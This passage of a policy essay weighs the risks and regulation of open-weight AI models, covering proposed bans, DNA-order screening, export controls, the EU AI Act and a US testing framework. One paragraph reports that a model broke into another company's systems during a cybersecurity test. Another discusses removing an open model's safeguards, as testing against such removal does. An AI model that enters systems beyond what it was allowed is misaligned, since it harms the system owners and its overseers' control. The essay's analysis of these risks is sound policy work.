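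MacCarthy proposes making safety reviews compulsory and banning models that fail. The usual objection is that weights spread around the world within minutes, so a US ban would stop only law-abiding Americans. MacCarthy replies that governments also ban guns and copyright infringement, although some people ignore the law. He adds that most people get weights from large hosting sites or run them on American companies' cloud servers, which US law can reach.

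This reply works better against casual misuse than against a determined attacker. A ban would keep a dangerous model out of schools and companies and make it harder for a novice to find, and the need for expensive chips would stop some people from running it privately. Somebody willing to spend months on an attack would probably still get a copy. MacCarthy accepts that companies and customers abroad are the real enforcement problem, and hopes that the US and China can cooperate on it. He thinks the US would have more leverage if all models, open or closed, had to meet American safety rules to enter the US market.

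The remaining option is to protect other points in the chain, such as the purchase of DNA in biology. Many companies that make DNA to order check whether a requested sequence looks dangerous and whether the customer has a legitimate reason to want it. If this screening worked well, it could be the sixth step in the earlier example, keeping an attacker's overall chance of success low however good the explanations became. It would work the same way if the attacker used a closed model, a foreign open model or a textbook, and it would affect only those students who order DNA.

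Screening DNA orders offers limited protection because an attacker needs just one company that doesn't check. Some routes to an attack may not require an order at all, and screening does nothing to prevent cyber attacks or shootings.

*How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still reduce the risk after a developer has published the weights, but only if they are applied at the right chokepoints. A model file is easy to copy, while physical supplies and large amounts of computing power are harder to move unnoticed.

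These positions overlap more than the public argument suggests. Somebody who wants nearly all models to be open has good reason to support better screening, because it makes openness safer. Screening would also be worth having if one developer decided to delay a release, since another might not. The conflict is over the few models that seem to help with something catastrophic that no outside defence yet covers. I expect reasonable people to disagree about those models even when they look at the same trial, because they differ on how much proof to demand before giving up a benefit.

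### What the rules require

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, exempts developers of free and open models from part of the technical documentation it requires for closed models. The exemption doesn't cover models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes once training has used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Developers of such models must test them (including by deliberately attacking their safeguards), assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models against security threats. These duties apply to any developer that puts such a model on the European market, wherever the developer is based.

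The original timetable started these duties in August 2025 and allowed the European Commission to fine developers from August 2026. The Act doesn't prohibit anyone from publishing weights. A developer can comply by showing that it has assessed the risks and reduced them to an acceptable level, but some duties suit open models poorly. For example, a developer will find it hard to report an incident involving a private copy that it can't see.

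A voluntary code of practice, finished in July 2025, explains how developers can meet the requirements. According to *Beyond the Binary*, the code acknowledges that open models are hard to monitor after release, so it emphasises safeguards before release, clear documentation, and warnings to the people who build on the model. Mistral, which publishes open models, had reportedly committed to it.

The United States relies on a voluntary review, set up by an executive order in June 2026, that lets developers give the government early access to their most capable models for cybersecurity testing. When the White House settled the details in August, it left out open models. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the framework covers only closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, and that it does not clearly define "state of the art". According to Fortune (2026), the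 director of the National Security Agency decides which models are covered, and the tests used to decide may be classified.

MacCarthy objects that the reasons for reviewing closed models apply equally to open ones. Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1, for instance, got into another company's systems during a cybersecurity test. Meta plans to publish the weights of the next version, and MacCarthy doesn't think publishing them justifies exempting that version from the tests.

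A review of an open model can test what the model is able to do after somebody removes its safeguards, as OpenAI tried to do with gpt-oss. Some people say that reviewing open models is pointless because users can strip out any safeguards the review requires, and such testing is a better reply to them than MacCarthy's, which is that people can defeat the safeguards of closed models too. That is true, but the developer of a closed model can repair its safeguards.

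The exclusion may not last. PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models Back* (2026), citing WIRED, reported on 13 August that the White House was preparing to include open models once they reached the frontier. A longer account of the WIRED story, 凤凰网科技's *消息称白宫态度转变拟扩大AI监管，开放模型也将被纳入* (2026), says an official expected the change within a few months. The threshold would be abilities comparable to those of Anthropic's Mythos-class models and OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

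That account also describes a dilemma for officials. If only closed models can get government approval, companies may avoid open models even when they are cheaper, which would discourage American developers from making open models. But tests lasting up to 30 days could also hold those developers back. Fortune reports that smaller and open-source laboratories similarly fear the framework will entrench closed models as "government-approved".

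The framework was still secret on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Outsiders can't check which tests a reviewed model has passed while the framework stays secret. Thirty days would also be too short for a laboratory trial like Active Site's, so any review of biological risk would have to rely on benchmarks, expert testing and earlier trials.

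Including open models in the framework might make less difference than it sounds, because the framework depends on companies choosing to cooperate with the US government. Kimi K3.1 Pro has since done about as well as Claude Mythos 5 in the UK's cyber tests, so at least one open model seems to be near the proposed cyber threshold, but its developer is Chinese. In Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy says the framework was "never going to be the right tool" for Chinese open models such as Kimi K3 and Qwen.

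### Predictions that events can test

Much of this debate consists of claims about an attack that hasn't happened. *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, published by Harvard's Belfer Center in October 2026, makes nine falsifiable predictions about how the first major AI-enabled attack may happen. In a pre-mortem, people imagine that something has already gone wrong and work backwards to the causes. The paper describes two hypothetical scenarios and examines how mistakes by AI developers, distributors and governments might contribute to a cyber, biological or chemical attack.

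Predictions about how an attack would happen can be more informative than a probability that one will. If forecasters put the chance of a major outbreak in 2028 at 0.2% and none occurs, that is weak evidence for their estimate, because there would probably have been no outbreak even if the true risk were 2%. If an attack does happen, investigators may be able to learn who carried it out, what training they had, which model they used and which safeguards failed. Those facts would be direct evidence about whether novices or specialists pose the greater risk, and whether publishing the weights made a difference.

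However, such predictions remain untested until a major attack takes place. Years without an attack would not show that the Belfer Center was wrong about how one would happen. A single attack would not settle the question either, since the first attacker could be trained and the second a novice. Foiled plots could provide earlier evidence if the authorities publish enough about them.

People would also have to agree on what counts as "AI-enabled". For example, they still dispute whether ChatGPT helped the Tumbler Ridge shooter. An attacker who ran an open model privately and then destroyed the computer might leave no sign of having used AI, so the attacks most relevant to releasing weights could be the hardest to recognise.
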